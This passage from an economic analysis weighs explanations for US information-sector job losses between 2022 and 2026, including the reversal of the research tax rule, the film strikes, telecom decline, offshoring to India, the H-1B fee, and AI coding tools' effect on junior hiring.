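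Congress largely reversed the rule in July 2025. For tax years that begin after 2024, companies can again immediately deduct the cost of domestic research, including software development, according to PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025). They can also deduct what remains of their 2022–2024 domestic research costs over one or two years, and small businesses can apply the new rule back to 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025). Companies still have to spread deductions for research abroad over multiple years.

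If the tax rule had been a major cause of the slump, its reversal should have increased hiring from late 2025, especially since many companies were receiving several years of delayed deductions at once. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Big Beautiful Success Story* (2025) gives the example of Finta, a San Francisco software start-up with fewer than a dozen employees, which planned to fill five positions in the United States instead of abroad. The committee wrote the law and had good reason to look for such examples. In the official figures, however, nonsupervisory employment at software publishers stayed flat and data processing lost jobs faster than before.

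### Film and television

Film and sound recording lost 123,000 jobs between November 2022 and October 2026, more than any other industry in the sector. Over-hiring does not explain the loss, because employment at the 2022 peak was only about 3 percent above its 2019 average.

The screenwriters' union went on strike from May to September 2023 and the actors' union from July to November. The establishment survey doesn't count strikers who go unpaid for the whole pay period, and productions that shut down also stop paying camera crews, drivers and set builders. At the time, the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed the industry's loss of about 45,000 jobs between May and September to the strikes. Such losses should reverse once work resumes, and some did. The strikes therefore explain a deep dip in 2023 but not why the industry was still so small three years later.

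A lasting fall in production is a better explanation. Studios spent heavily on new series to attract streaming subscribers, until investors began to demand profits in 2022. The television network FX counted 599 scripted series for US audiences in 2022 and 516 in 2023. Producers hire most crews for one project at a time, so employment falls when companies order fewer series, even if no studio announces a layoff. Subsidies in countries such as Britain and Canada have also drawn filming away from the United States.

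About five-sixths of the industry's job losses came before October 2025, a period when few studios used AI to replace filming on a large scale. AI contributed indirectly, because both unions demanded limits on its use, which made the disputes harder to settle. AI may have contributed more to the 20,000 jobs lost in the latest year, but a fall in the number of productions would be enough to explain those losses too.

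### Telecommunications

Telephone companies have been cutting jobs for 25 years. The industry had roughly 1.4 million jobs in 2001 and 661,000 in November 2022, an average decline of about 3.5 percent a year.

Mergers, such as T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint in 2020, let telecom companies close duplicate offices and shops and run one network instead of two. The share of American adults living in homes with mobile phones but no landline rose from about one in twenty in 2004 to three in four by 2023. Mobile and fibre networks need fewer technicians per customer than copper lines, which need frequent repairs. Companies have also automated fault-finding and moved much of their customer service to websites and apps.

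If the industry had kept shrinking at its earlier rate of 3.5 percent a year after November 2022, it would have lost about 85,000 jobs by October 2026, more than four-fifths of the 102,000 it actually lost. This comparison does not show whether the decline had the same causes after November 2022 as before.

In the latest year, employment fell 5.9 percent, or 35,000 jobs, about 14,000 more than the long-term rate would imply. Verizon announced in November 2025 that it would cut more than 13,000 jobs, which could account for most of the difference. The company said the cuts would reduce costs and simplify its operations. AI customer service may have made some of them possible, but telephone companies made similar cuts long before they had it.

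### Work moved to India

An American company can reduce its US payroll by hiring a supplier in India or by opening its own office there. Both are old practices, but remote work during the pandemic probably made managers more comfortable with distant teams. If offshoring explains the recent losses, IT employment in India should be rising as US IT employment falls.

Kumar gives figures for five large Indian suppliers: Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. They employ about 1.5 million people in total and depend heavily on US clients. Their combined staff fell by about 69,000 in the financial year to March 2024, rose by 12,718 the next year and fell by 6,981 in the year to March 2026.

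These figures do not suggest that US jobs moved to the five companies. If the companies had taken over 119,000 jobs, the number the US information sector lost in the year to October 2026, their staff would have grown by about 8 percent. Instead, it shrank by half a percent in the latest financial year. The companies made their largest cut in 2023 and early 2024, when US employment was falling quickly. Their staff grew again as the US decline slowed, then shrank in a year when US losses picked up. Three years of data cannot establish a pattern, but one would expect this similar timing if the same clients were cutting spending in both countries.

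The combined total hides differences between the companies. TCS said in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, more than the five companies' combined net job loss. If it made those cuts without hiring replacements, the other four together added a small number of jobs.

Foreign companies' own offices in India are a more likely destination for US jobs. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, and the consultancy Zinnov estimated that these offices, known as global capability centres, employed about 1.9 million people in the financial year 2024. That was more than the five suppliers combined, and several hundred thousand more than five years earlier. If a bank replaces Infosys with its own engineers in Bengaluru, Infosys needs fewer staff, but no work returns to the United States. The suppliers' job losses therefore don't rule out continued offshoring.

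Many of these offices belong to banks, retailers and manufacturers, whose US technology staff are not counted in the information sector. Suppose the offices add 100,000 people a year and a tenth of them do work that an employee in the US information sector would otherwise have done. That would explain 10,000 lost jobs, or about 8 percent of the sector's loss over the latest year. The one-tenth share is a guess, and the true share could be several times larger or smaller.

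US policy has pushed tech employment both up and down. In September 2025, the government introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. The fee adds about $33,000 a year to the cost of employing an engineer who stays three years. An employer could respond by hiring an American or by employing the engineer in India. Employing the engineer in India leaves US payroll employment lower than it would otherwise have been, because the establishment survey counts visa holders. Tax rules favour hiring the American, since a company can deduct an American developer's salary immediately but must spread the deduction for a developer in India over fifteen years.

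The fee came too late to explain much of the decline up to September 2026. New H-1B workers under the annual quota usually start on October 1, and employers had already applied for those starting in October 2025. The fee also does not apply to most foreign students already in the country who switch to the visa. Engineers whom Indian suppliers bring to the United States are mostly counted in computer systems design, which is outside the information sector.

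Kumar treats falling US technology employment as a possible problem for the Indian suppliers. It could also help them, because a company that wants to save money may replace its own staff with cheaper contractors. The figures weakly support Kumar's view. US information companies are only some of the suppliers' clients, so technology budgets at banks, insurers and retailers probably matter more to the suppliers than the sector's payroll. The suppliers' headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of their workload. If AI lets an engineer in India finish more work, a supplier can win new contracts without hiring, but its clients demand lower prices for the same reason.

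### Causes that are hard to separate from AI

The tax rule, the rate increases and the end of the pandemic boom all came in the eleven months before ChatGPT's release, so a downturn in employment in late 2022 is consistent with any of them. Film strikes and the decline of landlines are easier to tell apart from AI because they affected particular industries or began much earlier.

Crane and Soto tried to separate the causes by asking whether whole industries shrank or programmers became a smaller share of their staff. A software company that loses customers or can no longer borrow cheaply should cut programmers and other staff in similar proportions, while one that uses AI for part of its programming should cut a larger share of its programmers than of its other staff.

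Before November 2022, the number of coders in the United States grew by about 4.9 percent a year. Growth then slowed by 3.9 percentage points. Adjusted for slower growth in the industries where coders work, the slowdown was 3.2 points. Industry-wide causes such as over-hiring and interest rates therefore account for about a sixth of the slowdown. In the industries that employ the most coders, they account for more than two-fifths (2.7 of 6.2 points).

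The rest is not necessarily due to AI. The tax rule raised the cost of developers specifically, although coder employment fell behind even in industries where the rule should have mattered less. A statistical test dated the break to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, but the gap became large only in mid-2024. Reasonable changes to the definition of a coder made about half of the results statistically insignificant. Like comparisons of exposed and unexposed jobs, the method also misses any effect of AI that reduces all kinds of staff equally.

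By 2026, Congress had reversed the tax rule and interest rates had fallen from their peak, so these are weaker alternatives to AI as explanations for the latest job losses. Offshoring has become harder to separate from AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) points out that AI coding tools can help developers abroad communicate with US colleagues and learn a company's private software. When an employer moves a programming job to India because of such a tool, both offshoring and AI contribute to the loss of the US job.

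The study examined GitHub Copilot at established companies and found that adopting it reduced hiring of junior software engineers by roughly 40 percent. Its checks made budget cycles and general hiring freezes unlikely explanations. Total technical headcount did not change in the first year because new hires are few compared with existing staff. Even a strong effect of AI on hiring can therefore take years to show in employment totals, and by then other causes will have changed them too.
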